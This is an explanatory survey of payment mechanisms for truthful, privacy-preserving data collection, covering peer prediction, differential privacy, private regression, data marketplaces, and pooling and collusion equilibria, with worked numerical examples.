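To prove this, Wang and colleagues imagine a helper who tells the collector the true state. Under any real payment rule, an employee's pay may depend on her colleagues' reports, which depend on the state. With the helper, the collector could ignore those reports and pay her the average she would have received in that state, without changing her incentives or her average pay. Therefore, no real rule can cost less on average than the cheapest rule that uses the helper.

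That cheapest rule pays nothing for a report that disagrees with the state, since paying for wrong reports would add to the bill and weaken the incentive. Suppose both states are equally likely at first, and a correct report earns a reward R. An employee who reports her true opinion with probability p is correct with probability (1 − θ) + (2θ − 1)p. Raising ε slightly increases p at the rate e^ε/(e^ε + 1)². She stops at the ε where the extra pay no longer exceeds the extra privacy cost:

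R(2θ − 1) · e^ε/(e^ε + 1)² = g′(ε).

Solving for R and multiplying by the probability of a correct report gives V(ε). At ε = 1 the reward is $8.48, and she earns it 63.9 percent of the time, for an average of $5.41.

If the states are not equally likely, the rule pays more for correctly reporting the less likely one. With initial probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, the rewards at ε = 1 are $6.06 and $14.13, so respondents gain no advantage by always naming the more likely state. The average payment is still $5.41.

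| ε | Reports true opinion | Privacy cost | Reward if correct | Average from tossing a coin | Minimum payment V(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | $0.10 | $6.68 | $3.34 | $3.44 |
| 1 | 73.1% | $1.00 | $8.48 | $4.24 | $5.41 |
| 3 | 95.3% | $3.00 | $36.89 | $18.45 | $28.46 |
| 5 | 99.3% | $5.00 | $250.70 | $125.35 | $199.55 |

The payment is much larger than the privacy cost because an employee can toss a coin, reveal nothing and still be right half the time. At ε = 1, a coin toss earns $4.24. The informative report earns $1.17 more, which slightly exceeds its privacy cost of $1. If the collector could charge people for wrong reports, it could make coin tosses earn nothing.

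For the same reason, as ε approaches zero, the payment V(ε) approaches 2g′(0)/(2θ − 1), which is $3.33 here, rather than zero. Even an employee who reveals almost nothing must find it worthwhile to reveal that little, at $1 per unit of ε. The payment would approach zero only if the first small loss of privacy cost almost nothing, as with g(ε) = ε².

At the other extreme, as ε increases, the minimum payment grows without limit. Going from ε = 3 to ε = 4 makes a true report only 3 percentage points more likely but costs the employee another dollar, so the reward has to grow roughly in proportion to e^ε. At ε = 10, she misreports about once in 22,000 reports, and the minimum payment is about $29,400. A report that is certain to be true requires an infinite ε, so under these assumptions no finite payment is enough to get one.

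A collector who wants undistorted answers therefore needs either respondents' trust or a limit on what they can lose. Such a limit is plausible, because an employee can lose a job only once. However, Wang and colleagues' assumptions about g rule it out. If an employee lost $1 per unit of ε up to a maximum of $5, a helper's reward of about $93 would make the exact truth her best choice, and the average payment would be $74. If the maximum were $10, the reward would have to be about $13,500.

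### Replacing the helper with a majority vote

In practice the collector has no helper, so it uses the majority of the other reports as its best guess about the state. Anyone who declines or is the only participant receives nothing. Everyone else receives a reward if her report matches the majority of the others' reports, and nothing otherwise.

The reward has to be larger than the helper's because the majority is sometimes wrong. With ten employees at ε = 1, the majority of the other nine is right about 81 percent of the time, so the reward rises from $8.48 to $13.74 and the average payment from $5.41 to $8.04. With 100 employees, the average payment is about $5.43. Wang and colleagues prove that the excess over V(ε) shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

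No real rule can reach V(ε) exactly. Any combination of blurred reports can occur in either state, so a rule that is guaranteed never to reward a wrong report can never pay anyone. As in other forms of peer prediction, the vote gives the right incentives only if colleagues behave as intended, which here means blurring their reports at the chosen ε, and it also allows a pooling equilibrium.

### How many answers to buy

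The collector can buy many heavily blurred answers or a few clear ones. Let η be the largest acceptable probability of drawing the wrong conclusion about the state, and let a be the probability that one blurred report is correct. With N reports, the probability of error is at most e^(−N·I), where

I = ½ ln[1/(4a(1 − a))]

measures how much information each report provides. The best ε is the one with the most information per dollar, meaning the highest I/V(ε).

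In the example, the best ε is about 1.73. At that value, employees report their true opinion 85 percent of the time and earn about $9.25 each. For η = 0.001, the collector needs 72 people and pays them about $666 in total.

| ε | People needed for η = 0.001 | Total payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 15,400 | about $53,000 |
| 1.73 | 72 | $666 |
| 3 | 40 | $1,139 |

Spreading the privacy loss over a very large group is a poor strategy here, because each additional person costs at least $3.33 however little she reveals. A trusted collector's total payment, by contrast, stays the same or falls as the group grows.

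Wang and colleagues prove that the majority vote costs at most about one person's payment more than the optimum. Any rule with non-negative payments that guarantees the same error bound costs at least 71 payments of $9.25, or about $657. The majority vote costs 72 such payments, plus a small amount that vanishes as η approaches zero. Greater certainty is fairly cheap, since reducing η to 0.0001 adds about 24 people and $220.

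All this requires the collector to know people's privacy costs. If the costs differ but are known, each person's g′ replaces the common one in the formula. For unknown costs, *Fundamental Limits in Data Privacy* (Wang, 2016) proposes payments that can be negative. People whose costs are above a threshold stay out, and the rest give reports of a guaranteed quality. As the population grows, the total expected payment approaches zero while the collector still meets its accuracy target. But the collector must be able to charge people, and leaving out those who value privacy most could bring back selection bias.

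### When respondents learn from their friends

Employees who talk to one another can give accurate reports without losing any privacy. Akbay, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Impact of Social Learning on Privacy-Preserving Data Collection*, extend the model to respondents who hear their friends' opinions, possibly with errors. In equilibrium, a respondent either blurs her own opinion as before or gives an answer based only on what her friends think. In the model, she loses no privacy with the second kind of answer because it doesn't depend on her own opinion, but it can still be informative. If three friends are each independently right 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 89.6 percent of the time.

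When a respondent hears her friends' opinions without errors, she needs her own opinion only if theirs are evenly split. If three friends split two to one, for example, her own opinion could at most create a tie. If she hears their opinions with errors, she follows her friends only when their majority is larger.

Akbay and colleagues prove, for two equally likely states, that if reports based on friends' opinions are accurate enough for the collector, it can make the total payment as small as it likes. Respondents lose no privacy by giving such reports, so any small reward for agreeing with the majority is enough. For higher accuracy, the collector has to pay some people to reveal their own opinions. In simulations with 250 people, and on a real network of 5,242 physicists linked by joint papers, the collector obtained accurate estimates for much smaller payments when respondents talked with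 their friends than when they did not.

The privacy accounting is incomplete, though, because a report based on friends' opinions can reveal something about the friends. Akbay and colleagues leave a full treatment to later work, but argue that this leak is negligible because an attacker could be sure of one friend's opinion only by knowing what the respondent heard from all the others, and only if those others were evenly split.

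The idea also depends on everyone having evidence about the same fact. A professor cannot learn from her friends whether she has AIDS. If 5 percent of professors had it and each one reported the majority answer among three randomly chosen colleagues, only about 0.7 percent would report "yes".

### Contributors who receive no payment

Some people contribute data because they value the result, as in medical research. *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects* (Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau, 2015) analyzes contributors who decide whether to take part and how precise their data will be. As in the unpaid data pools that Bassily and colleagues studied, contributors are tempted to add too much noise, because each bears the full loss of her own privacy but receives only part of the benefit she creates.

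The collector can improve the estimate without spending anything by refusing data below a minimum precision. Chessa and colleagues prove that this can raise accuracy substantially, and *A short paper on the incentives to share private information* reports a strict improvement for estimates of a population average. The minimum works because a contributor who would otherwise give very noisy data must either meet it or give nothing, and giving nothing would make the estimate worse for her too.

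Suppose, for example, that each of 100 people loses an amount equal to the variance of the estimate, and has a privacy cost proportional to the square of her precision (one divided by the variance of her noisy answer). The highest minimum precision that all 100 would accept is 26 percent above what they would choose without a minimum, and it reduces the variance of the estimate by 21 percent. If the minimum were higher, some of them would do better to leave.

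### What distrust costs

In a survey that measures a share, having respondents add the noise instead of the collector greatly increases the error. In the base example of 10,000 professors, the trusted collector's noise has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points at ε = 0.006. If the professors blurred their own answers at that ε, the error would be about 167 points, too large for the estimate to be useful. Reducing it to 2.4 points would take about 50 million respondents.

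Alternatively, the 10,000 professors could each accept an ε of 0.43, about 70 times as large as before. At a privacy cost of $1,000 per unit of ε, compensation alone would rise from $59,900 to about $4.3 million.

The difference arises because a trusted collector adds one draw of noise to the total, while respondents who distrust the collector each add their own. Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition*, derive the corresponding limits for people with different privacy levels. When respondents add noise to their own data, the lowest achievable mean squared error is inversely proportional to the sum of their squared ε's. If everyone's ε is halved, the collector needs four times as many people to reach the same error.

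Fallah and colleagues also prove that a collector is never worse off with the central arrangement, because a trusted collector could always blur each answer itself and proceed as if respondents had done so. It usually has better options. The result applies to collectors who can verify the data but do not know how much people value their privacy, and it assumes those values are unrelated to the data.

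A respondent who cares a lot about privacy may still lose less of it under the local arrangement. Fallah and colleagues give an example in which the collector drops the most cautious person's data under the local arrangement, where people blur their own data, but uses it under the central arrangement, where they trust the collector. Under the central arrangement, dropping her data would give everyone else's more weight in the published estimate, which would raise their privacy losses and their payments. Under the local arrangement, each person's privacy loss depends only on how much they blur their own data, so dropping hers does not raise the others' losses or payments.

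Many people will trust a collector only partly. In *Bridging Central and Local Differential Privacy in Data Acquisition Mechanisms*, Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues let each person weight two privacy losses separately, one from what the collector learns from her report and one from what the public learns from the estimate. The collector asks for these weights, then sets each person's payment and both levels of protection. Blurred reports already protect people well from the public. If n people blur equally and count equally in the estimate, the privacy loss to the public is one nth of the loss to the collector, by the paper's measure. The paper again assumes that the data can be verified, so the mechanism gives people a reason to state their privacy concerns honestly, but not to report their bit honestly.

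### Choosing between the two arrangements

Whether the collector or the respondent should add the noise depends on what respondents believe, because people who distrust a collector will refuse or lie even if it is honest. Respondents cannot see whether a collector adds the noise it promised, but they can control a spinner or an app that blurs the answer on their own phone. Some collectors prefer local blurring even when people trust them. Wang and colleagues mention companies that collect browsing histories but would rather not hold raw data that a court could demand.

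The purpose of the survey matters too. Local blurring suits a collector who wants to settle one yes-or-no fact on which many people have independent evidence, because a few dozen moderately blurred answers may be enough. It also suits organisations with millions of users, whose noise largely averages out. (It does depend on people blurring as the theory predicts, which experiments on randomised response have tested.)

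A few thousand blurred answers will rarely be enough to estimate the share of people with a rare or embarrassing condition precisely at an ε that respondents would accept. A distrusted collector would probably do better to have an institution that respondents already trust, such as a university hospital, receive the answers and add the noise. In the professors' survey, it would be worth paying up to about $4 million for this.

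## Collecting more than a yes or no: regressions and averages

Researchers often want to know how one thing depends on another, such as whether professors who teach more also drink more. Each respondent supplies one or more features (here, her teaching load) and an outcome (how much she drinks). The collector fits a model that predicts the outcome from the features.

Cummings and colleagues adapted the private peer-prediction survey to regression in 2015. They assume that the collector can check the features but not the outcome. For example, the collector can check how much a professor teaches against university records, but has to rely on her own report of how much she drinks. The features and the outcome both count as private, because the published model could reveal something about either.

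### Scoring a professor against other people's slope

Suppose the collector measures teaching load x on a scale from −1 (lightest) to 1 (heaviest), and drinking y relative to the average on a scale from −2 to 2. The model is

y = w·x + individual difference,

where w is the slope the collector wants to know. Beforehand, every slope between −1 and 1 is equally likely, and so is every individual difference between −1 and 1.

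A professor with the heaviest load, x = 1, has an outcome of y = 1. Her individual difference is at most 1, so the slope cannot be negative, and she expects it to be 0.5. If she reported an outcome of 0.4 instead, the slope could be as low as −0.6, and the collector would infer that she expects a slope of 0.2.

If nobody cared about privacy, the collector could fit a slope to the other professors' data by ordinary least squares and pay her

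A − K(p − 2pq + q²).

Here p is the outcome that the others' slope predicts for someone with her teaching load, and q is the prediction based on her own report. The payment is a rescaled Brier score, with A and K set by the collector. Her average payment is highest when q equals the p she expects, and any gap between the two lowers it by K times the gap squared. With K = $100, reporting 0.4 instead of 1 costs her 100 × (0.5 − 0.2)², or $9, on average.

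A professor with an average load (x = 0) receives the same payment whatever she reports, because both predictions are zero. Her report doesn't affect the fitted slope either, so a lie would do no harm. With a load of 0.1, every report between −0.9 and 0.9 earns the same payment but slightly affects the slope.

### Why a private slope is biased

Honesty is the best choice in this scheme because least squares is unbiased, meaning the fitted slope equals the true one on average. But the collector cannot make a least-squares slope private by adding noise. With one feature, the slope is the sum of x·y divided by the sum of x². If every other professor had an average load (x = 0) and Ann's load were 0.01, her data alone would determine the slope. It would be 100 if she reported an outcome of 1, and −100 if she reported −1. With an even smaller load she could move it further, so no fixed amount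 of noise can hide her report.

Cummings and colleagues therefore use ridge regression, which adds a constant γ to the denominator. In the example, one person can then change the slope by at most 6/γ, so adding Laplace noise with scale 6/(γε) makes the slope ε-differentially private.

The constant also shrinks the slope toward zero. If the sum of x² is 900 and γ is 100, a true slope of 0.5 comes out as 0.45 on average. The professor then expects p to be 0.45, so she would earn the most by reporting an outcome of 0.9 instead of the true outcome of 1, although the gain is only 25 cents at K = $100.

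If the features follow the distribution Cummings and colleagues assume, the collector could correct for this by shrinking each professor's forecast by the same percentage. They instead let γ grow more slowly than the number of respondents, so the bias eventually disappears.

### Two groups and three slopes

The collector randomly divides the professors into two groups. It calculates a noisy slope from each group and a third from everyone, and publishes only the third. It scores each professor against the slope from the other group, so her own report cannot affect the slope used to set her pay.

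A participant's data are used in both the published slope and her own group's slope, each with privacy level ε, so the total is 2ε. Her payment depends only on her own data and the noisy slopes, so the result is joint differential privacy, as in the yes-or-no survey.

### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantees depend on a number r that the collector chooses. Its upper limit is between 1/4 and 1/2, depending on how rare very high privacy costs are. With n respondents, and leaving out constant factors:

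- The privacy level is n^(r−1).
- All but a share n^(−r) of people are willing to take part, and none of them can gain more than n^(r−3/2) by lying if the others follow the same strategy.
- The squared error of the slope is n^(−r).
- The total payment is n^(r−1/2).

All five quantities approach zero as n grows. (The printed proof gives only n^(−r/2) for the squared error, because it bounds one term loosely. A tighter bound on that term gives the stated rate.)

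This is an approximate equilibrium, a weaker guarantee than in the yes-or-no survey, where honesty was the best choice for everyone whose privacy cost coefficient c was below the threshold τ. A participant may still gain by lying, but the gain is small in absolute terms.

The possible gain from lying may not be small compared with the average payment per person, since both are about n^(r−3/2). The multiplier K, which determines the penalty for lying, is only n^(−3/2). As the survey gets larger, the privacy that people with a c close to τ might save by lying therefore grows relative to the penalty.

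### A million professors

Cummings and colleagues report no simulations, but applying their formulas to the example with a million professors and r = 0.2 gives a γ of about 251,000 and an ε of about 0.000016. These figures are only illustrative, because the paper's probability bound guarantees nothing when there is exactly one feature.

The noise in the published slope then averages about 1.5 in size, although the true slope is never larger than 1. The collector would do better to publish zero without asking anyone. Reducing the average noise to 0.1 with the same r would take about 600 million billion respondents. The noise also grows with the number of features. With ten features, the noise vector is ten times as long on average, although the paper's lemma gives the same average noise for any number of features.

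The bias is also large. Ridge regression shrinks the published slope by about 43 percent and each group's slope by about 60 percent. The professor with an outcome of 1 would expect p to be about 0.2, so she would earn the most by reporting 0.4.

She would gain almost nothing by doing so, because the payments to all million professors would total about 5 cents. This figure assumes that privacy costs are at most c·ε², as in the belief-based model. If they were c·ε, compensating everyone up to the threshold would cost about $2,000, and the total would grow with the square root of n.

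A collector can get a useful slope by offering less privacy and paying more. With ε = 0.01 for each slope and γ = 10,000, the noise averages 0.06 and the published slope shrinks by only about 3 percent. At the same τ of about $63, compensation comes to roughly $25,000 under the quadratic model. But about 63,000 people could still lie without contradicting the theorem. If each misreported by one unit in the direction that raised the slope, it would rise by about 0.09.

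### Counts, categories and many features

Linear regression with bounded data doesn't suit many surveys, because outcomes may be yes-or-no answers or counts, and a few people may have extreme values. *Truthful Generalized Linear Models* (Qiu, Liu and Wang, 2022) extends the method to these cases. Generalised linear models include logistic regression, for yes-or-no outcomes, and Poisson regression, for counts.

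Fitting such models usually takes many rounds of calculation, and each round would need its own noise. Qiu and colleagues use a formula that needs only one round. The collector cuts off extreme outcomes, transforms the outcomes to the scale on which the model is linear, fits the result by least squares and adds noise. The features must be sub-Gaussian, meaning extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve, but the outcomes need only a finite fourth moment. A separate version for linear regression also allows heavy-tailed features. The privacy guarantee is weaker than before because it can fail for a small share of unlikely datasets.

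In *Truthful High Dimensional Sparse Linear Regression*, Zhu, Manseur and colleagues (2024) consider surveys with more features than respondents, such as thousands of genetic markers for a few hundred people. They assume that only a few features matter, that most pairs of features are nearly uncorrelated, and that features and outcomes are sub-Gaussian. The collector adds noise to two summaries, one of how the features vary together and one of how they vary with the outcome, because adding it to the fitted coefficients would take far too much. It then sets small entries in the first summary to zero, calculates the coefficients, and sets the small coefficients to zero.

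Both papers keep the two groups and the Brier-type payments. The table gives the stated rates, omitting constants and logarithms. The collector chooses r within the range shown.

| Model | Range of r | Privacy cost at most about | Share who may be dishonest | Squared error | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, bounded data (Cummings and colleagues) | 0 to at most 1/2 | c·ε² | n^(−r) | n^(−r) | n^(r−1/2) |
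| Linear, sub-Gaussian features (Qiu and colleagues) | 1/4 to 1/3 | c·ε⁴ | n^(−3r) | n^(−r) | n^(1−4r) |
| Logistic (Qiu and colleagues) | 1/4 to 1/2 | c·ε⁴ | n^(−3r) | n^(2r−1) | n^(1−4r) |
| Poisson (Qiu and colleagues) | 1/4 to 1/3 | c·ε⁴ | n^(−3r) | n^(3r−1) | n^(1−4r) |
| Linear, heavy-tailed data (Qiu and colleagues) | 1/9 to 1/8 | c·ε⁹ | n^(r−1) | n^(2r−1/4) | n^(1−9r) |
| Linear, many features (Zhu and colleagues) | 1/3 to 1/2 | c·ε³ | n^(−3r) | n^(2r−1) | n^(1−3r) |

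The totals shrink largely because of the assumptions about privacy costs. For a professor with a c of $1,000 and an ε of 0.1, the ceiling on her loss is $100 under the linear model and $10 under the quadratic one. With ε⁴ it is 10 cents, and with ε⁹ a ten-thousandth of a cent. The belief-based model gives a reason for squaring ε. Zhu and colleagues say they need a higher power because they allow outcomes without a fixed limit.

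The newer methods also tolerate very few dishonest people. With a million respondents and r = 0.3, Qiu and colleagues' linear version allows about four. The method for many features allows fewer than one, and that number falls as the survey grows. Both papers can set such low limits because they assume that the share of people with a c above any given level falls exponentially with that level.

For heavy-tailed data, the error shrinks so slowly that the result has little practical meaning. Even at the most favorable end of the range, halving the squared error would take about 69 billion times as many respondents.

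The logistic version has a more basic problem. Its estimate can move away from the truth as the number of respondents grows, because the formula transforms individual answers when the model describes only their average. Suppose x is 1 or −1 equally often, the true coefficient is 0.5 and everyone is honest. In the paper's notation the outcomes are also 1 and −1, and they match x about 73 percent of the time. With a million respondents and r = 0.3, the formula turns each outcome into 2.06 or −2.06, and the average fitted coefficient is 0.95. With a million times as many respondents it is 1.9. The Poisson version has the same flaw, since it replaces each zero with the logarithm of a number that approaches zero as n grows. The linear versions avoid the problem because they need no such transformation.

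Qiu and colleagues show that the gain from lying is limited, but acknowledge that they have not shown honesty to be each person's best choice. Their limit is again about as large as the average payment. Zhu and colleagues state a smaller limit, but their formula includes only a tiny fraction of the privacy cost that a lie might avoid.

### When data cost money to collect

A seller of data may have no privacy to lose. A laboratory that measures the strength of a material, for example, pays for each test, so it is tempted to make up results. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a collector who gathers such measurements from several contributors and sells them to buyers who want to know the mean of a normal distribution.

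If the collector pays $2 per measurement and each costs $1 to make, an honest contributor makes a $100 profit on 100 measurements. A dishonest one can make up 1,000 plausible numbers and make $2,000. Paying more per measurement would only make fabrication more attractive.

The solution is to compare contributors with one another. Each receives a fixed sum if she submits exactly the number of measurements the collector asked for. The collector then deducts an amount proportional to the squared difference between her mean and the other contributor's mean. Suppose the collector asks her for 100 measurements at a cost of $1 each. The payment rule is set so that, if she really makes k measurements and reports their mean honestly, her costs and the part of the average deduction that she can influence add up to

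k + 10,000/k dollars.

This is lowest at k = 100, where it equals $200. If she takes only 50 measurements, she saves $50 but raises the average deduction by $100. Padding her 50 measurements with 50 invented ones doesn't help, because invented numbers add no information about the true mean.

Chen and colleagues' mechanism needs only two contributors. The cheapest makes all the measurements except one, and the second-cheapest makes the last one as a check. But a single measurement is a very noisy check. If the main contributor makes 100 measurements, the average deduction is $10,100, and the fixed sum includes the same amount to offset it. Leaving aside her share of the profits, she would owe the collector money nearly a third of the time, often thousands of dollars for $100 worth of work. If two contributors made 50 measurements each, the average deduction would be only $100. Splitting the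 work evenly costs nothing extra when both have the same costs.

The mechanism requires the collector to know the contributors' costs and the variance of the data. It also assumes that nobody has outside information about the mean. A contributor who found the mean in a handbook could submit it 100 times without making any measurements and face a smaller average deduction than an honest contributor.

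### Two limits on any such marketplace

Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make collecting real data a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other contributors do. If the others make up their data, their reports contain no information about the true mean. A contributor can then pick any mean, generate numbers around it and receive the same average payment as she would for real measurements if that mean were the true one. She also saves the cost of collecting data. Honest work can still be an equilibrium, in which it is each contributor's best choice as long as the others also work honestly.

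They also prove a limit on efficiency. The ideal arrangement would give all the work to the cheapest contributor, but then the collector would have nothing to compare her data with. In any equilibrium with honest reports and real data, someone else has to make at least one measurement. The total benefit is the data's value to buyers minus collection costs. If the two lowest costs are $1.00 and $1.50 per measurement, this benefit is at least 50 cents below the ideal, and under their mechanism it is exactly 50 cents below.

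### Fabricated datasets that have the right mean

A comparison of means cannot detect every fake. A contributor whose real measurements average 5 could submit 100 copies of the number 5 without lowering her payment. This does not harm a buyer who wants only the mean, but it would mislead one who wants to know how much the measurements vary.

In *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing*, Clinton, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare whole distributions instead. The collector picks one value at random from the other contributors' data and finds what share of their remaining data is no larger than that value. It then uses the contributor's submission to forecast this share and penalizes her by the squared error. As in peer prediction, the collector makes the best possible forecast on her behalf, so she does best by submitting her real data.

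This exact result requires a known prior. Clinton and colleagues also give a simpler version that does not require a known prior. In that version, honesty is approximately the best choice, and the approximation improves with more data. In both versions, more real data lowers the average penalty. For text and images, the collector first converts each item into numerical features. In experiments, contributors who padded their datasets with output from simple fitted models, image generators or language models received larger penalties than honest ones.

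### What carries over to private data

The marketplace and the private regression both check answers by squaring the difference between what one person's data predict and what other people's data show. Part of the argument against dominant strategies also applies here. If everyone else's answers are meaningless, a professor can give whichever answer pays more. If answering honestly also reduces her privacy, no payment rule can make honesty her best choice in every case.

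The payments themselves would not suit a privacy-sensitive survey, because they are exact and so reveal other people's data, as in basic peer prediction. The main contributor knows her own mean, so she can use the amount deducted from her payment to narrow the checker's single measurement down to two possible values. Such a survey would need noisy payments like those of Cummings and colleagues.

Buying from the two cheapest sources would not work either. In the marketplace, every contributor measures the same distribution, so it doesn't matter who is chosen. But a professor can report only her own drinking, and the professors who would accept the least money to reveal it may well be those who drink least. The same problem would arise with clinics that submit patients' records. A clinic with unusually sick patients would lose money for reporting honestly, unless the collector compared it only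 with clinics that treat similar people.

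## How truthful reporting breaks down, and what can be done

The theorem behind the yes-or-no survey shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but professors may still not be honest. They may agree on their answers in advance, hold beliefs the collector did not foresee, or expect others to lie. They may also know more than the question asks, or care about something other than their average payment. The examples below use the survey of 10,000 professors, where an honest professor expects $7.28 if everyone else is honest.

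### When everyone gives the same answer

If everyone says "yes" whatever the truth, the measured share m is 100 percent. Each professor then receives $25.68 × 1 − $9.84, or about $15.83, while one who said "no" would owe $9.84. Nobody gains by being the only honest one, so this is a pooling equilibrium. By symmetry, each would also earn about $15.83 if everyone said "no". Either way, the collector pays about $158,000 and learns nothing.

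Pooling also protects privacy, because an answer that doesn't depend on the truth reveals nothing about it. An honest professor with a privacy cost coefficient c just under $1,000 may lose $5.99 in privacy and keep $1.28 of her $7.28. If everyone pools, she keeps all $15.83.

The difference is even larger for a rare disease. With the Beta(1, 19) prior and an α of 1 percent, pooling on "no" pays 2.3 times as much as honest reporting, and pooling on "yes" pays 25 times as much.

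*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) lists every equilibrium of peer prediction for a yes-or-no question. There are between seven and nine, depending on the break-even share, at which "yes" and "no" pay the same. In the professors' survey that share is 50 percent, which gives nine. The table shows seven of them, leaving privacy costs aside. The other two are the last two rows with "yes" and "no" swapped.

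| What professors do | Average payment | Published share if the truth is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | $7.28 | 40% |
| Everyone says "yes" | $15.83 | 100% |
| Everyone says "no" | $15.83 | 0% |
| Everyone lies | $7.28 | 60% |
| Everyone tosses a coin | $3.00 | 50% |
| A quarter of the sick say "no", others are honest | $6.21 | 30% |
| A quarter of the healthy say "yes", others are honest | $6.21 | 55% |

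Ghosh and colleagues suggest that honesty may be "focal", meaning that people who cannot talk to each other would naturally expect it, but they worry that people who can coordinate might choose an equilibrium in which they lose less privacy.

The suggestion is plausible for a harmless question. For a stigmatized condition, "no" is an equally obvious answer, and it pays more if everyone gives it. The second-to-last row of the table also shows that a little doubt can make lying the better choice. If healthy professors are honest, a sick professor who loses no privacy does best to say "yes" only if she expects more than three-quarters of the other sick professors to say it too. If she would lose $5.99 by being honest and nothing by lying, she needs to expect at least 92.5 percent of them to say it. Honesty could break down without any conspiracy, because sick professors doubt one another. The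 collector can help by telling respondents that honesty pays if others are honest. Kong and colleagues point out that an experiment with disappointing results did not do this.

A collector would notice complete pooling in the raw answers, because under the uniform prior the probability that 10,000 honest professors would all give the same answer is only 2 in 10,001. Partial pooling is much harder to see. If a quarter of the sick say "no", the published share is 30 percent, which looks no more unusual than the true share of 40 percent.

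### Making honesty the best-paid equilibrium

Kong and colleagues repair this in two steps. They first choose payments that make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium in which the answers carry information. They then fine each respondent whenever all the *other* respondents give the same answer. Her own answer cannot affect whether she is fined, so the fine doesn't change which answer is best for her. Pooling is still an equilibrium, but the fine makes it pay less than honesty.

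Honest respondents also pay the fine if their true answers all happen to match, so the group must be large enough to make this unlikely. If every prevalence between 50 and 90 percent is equally likely, 30 people are enough. With only two people, no such fix is possible.

In a private survey, a fine based on exact answers would violate differential privacy, because a single answer could determine whether thousands of people pay it. The collector can base the fine on the noisy share m instead. Suppose every professor pays a $10 fine if m is below 5 percent or above 95 percent. Under pooling, they pay the fine 97.5 percent of the time, which reduces the average payment to about $5.87. If everyone is honest, they pay it about 10 percent of the time, which reduces the average to about $6.27. Adding about $1 to every payment would make up for what honest professors lose.

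This works against pooling as long as each professor keeps her own earnings. But a group that shared its money could have one member in ten say "no", which would usually avoid the fine and still earn about $11 per person.

The full repair also requires a known prior under which "yes" and "no" are not equally likely. With the uniform prior, a population in which everyone lies looks the same as an honest one, so no payment rule based on the answers can treat them differently. Even with the fine, people therefore earn as much when everyone lies as when everyone is honest. If everyone believes a disease is rare, the same lie would push the share of "yes" answers to nearly 95 percent, and the collector would know that was wrong.

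*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a payment rule for surveys with several similar questions. The rule pays people for agreeing with each other, minus the agreement expected by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is the best-paid equilibrium, even when people differ in ability and can use a different strategy for each question, though Kong and colleagues note that lying on every question pays the same. The rule requires only that people who make an effort are at least as accurate as a coin toss.

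Under their rule, a few trustworthy people can also make careful honesty essentially the only equilibrium. This happens if each question has any chance, however small, of reaching someone who is honest and right more than half the time. The collector doesn't need to know who these people are. In the professors' survey, by contrast, a few reliably honest colleagues would make no difference. If everyone else said "no", a sick professor would prefer "yes" only if more than three-quarters of her colleagues were reliably honest.

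A similar idea works with one question per person if friends tend to be alike. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) pay a respondent 2 units if she agrees only with a friend, deduct 2 if she agrees only with a stranger, and pay nothing if the friend and the stranger give the same answer. Respondents therefore earn nothing if they all give the same answer. The paper tests the rule on data from 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, about a third of whom listened to Lady Gaga. True answers earned 0.37 units on average, while random answers earned close to zero.

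The rule needs no prior, but the collector has to know who is friends with whom, and friends must tend to share the trait. Such sharing is more plausible for drinking than for most diseases. The payments are also exact, so someone who earns 2 units learns that her friend gave the same answer as she did. As with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, if everyone reversed their answers, they would earn just as much.

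### When a group agrees on its answers

Even if most people are honest, a group can gain by agreeing on an answer. Its members lose money when the collector compares them with honest people, but earn more when it compares them with one another. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large the group must be for the gains to exceed the losses.

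In one example with 100 people, two-thirds are expected to have "yes" as their true answer. Someone whose own answer is "yes" expects 80 percent of the others to agree, and someone whose answer is "no" expects 60 percent to agree. The collector uses each person's answer to predict everyone else's, and pays her the average Brier score of those predictions. Before learning her own answer, each person expects to earn 0.63 if everyone is honest. If 40 people agree in advance to say "yes" whatever their true answers are, each of them expects about 0.68.

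The formula implies that at least 28 people must collude on "yes" to gain from it. The figure in the paper's text is 27, which is the largest group that cannot gain. Colluding on "no", the less common answer, takes at least 81 people. With a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, colluding on "yes" takes at least 29.

These figures assume that people join the colluding group before they know their own answers and care about their average gain. More cautious people might join only if they would not lose by it, whichever answer turned out to be true for them, and that would take a group of at least 45. In a group of 40, a member whose true answer is "no" would expect to earn 0.48 instead of the 0.52 she could earn by answering honestly.

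For the survey of 10,000 professors, the first formula gives a minimum colluding group of about a third of the population, and the second gives half. The second is more relevant because professors already know their diagnoses. But privacy costs can greatly reduce the size required. For example, suppose a sick professor would lose $5.99 by being honest and nothing by lying. If 15 percent of professors agree to say "no", she expects m to be about 57 percent, so a "no" pays her $1.28. She would keep the same amount after an honest "yes" if nobody colluded. A slightly larger group would make lying more attractive to her.

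Collusion can have a different effect when the reports are numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Colluders who all say "yes" agree with one another more often than honest people do, but sensors that all add the same amount to their readings leave the differences between those readings unchanged. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) considers such shifts among sensors that score one another's readings. The sensors that shift are penalized because their readings move away from the rest. The penalty shrinks as more sensors join them and disappears only when every sensor takes part. The calculation covers only shared shifts, so sensors that all reported the same invented number might do better.

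Collusion may show up in the raw data as a department whose members all give the same answer. If 40 percent of professors are sick and their illnesses are independent, the chance that all 40 members of a department would truthfully answer "no" is about 1 in 750 million. Many submissions at nearly the same time would be another warning sign.

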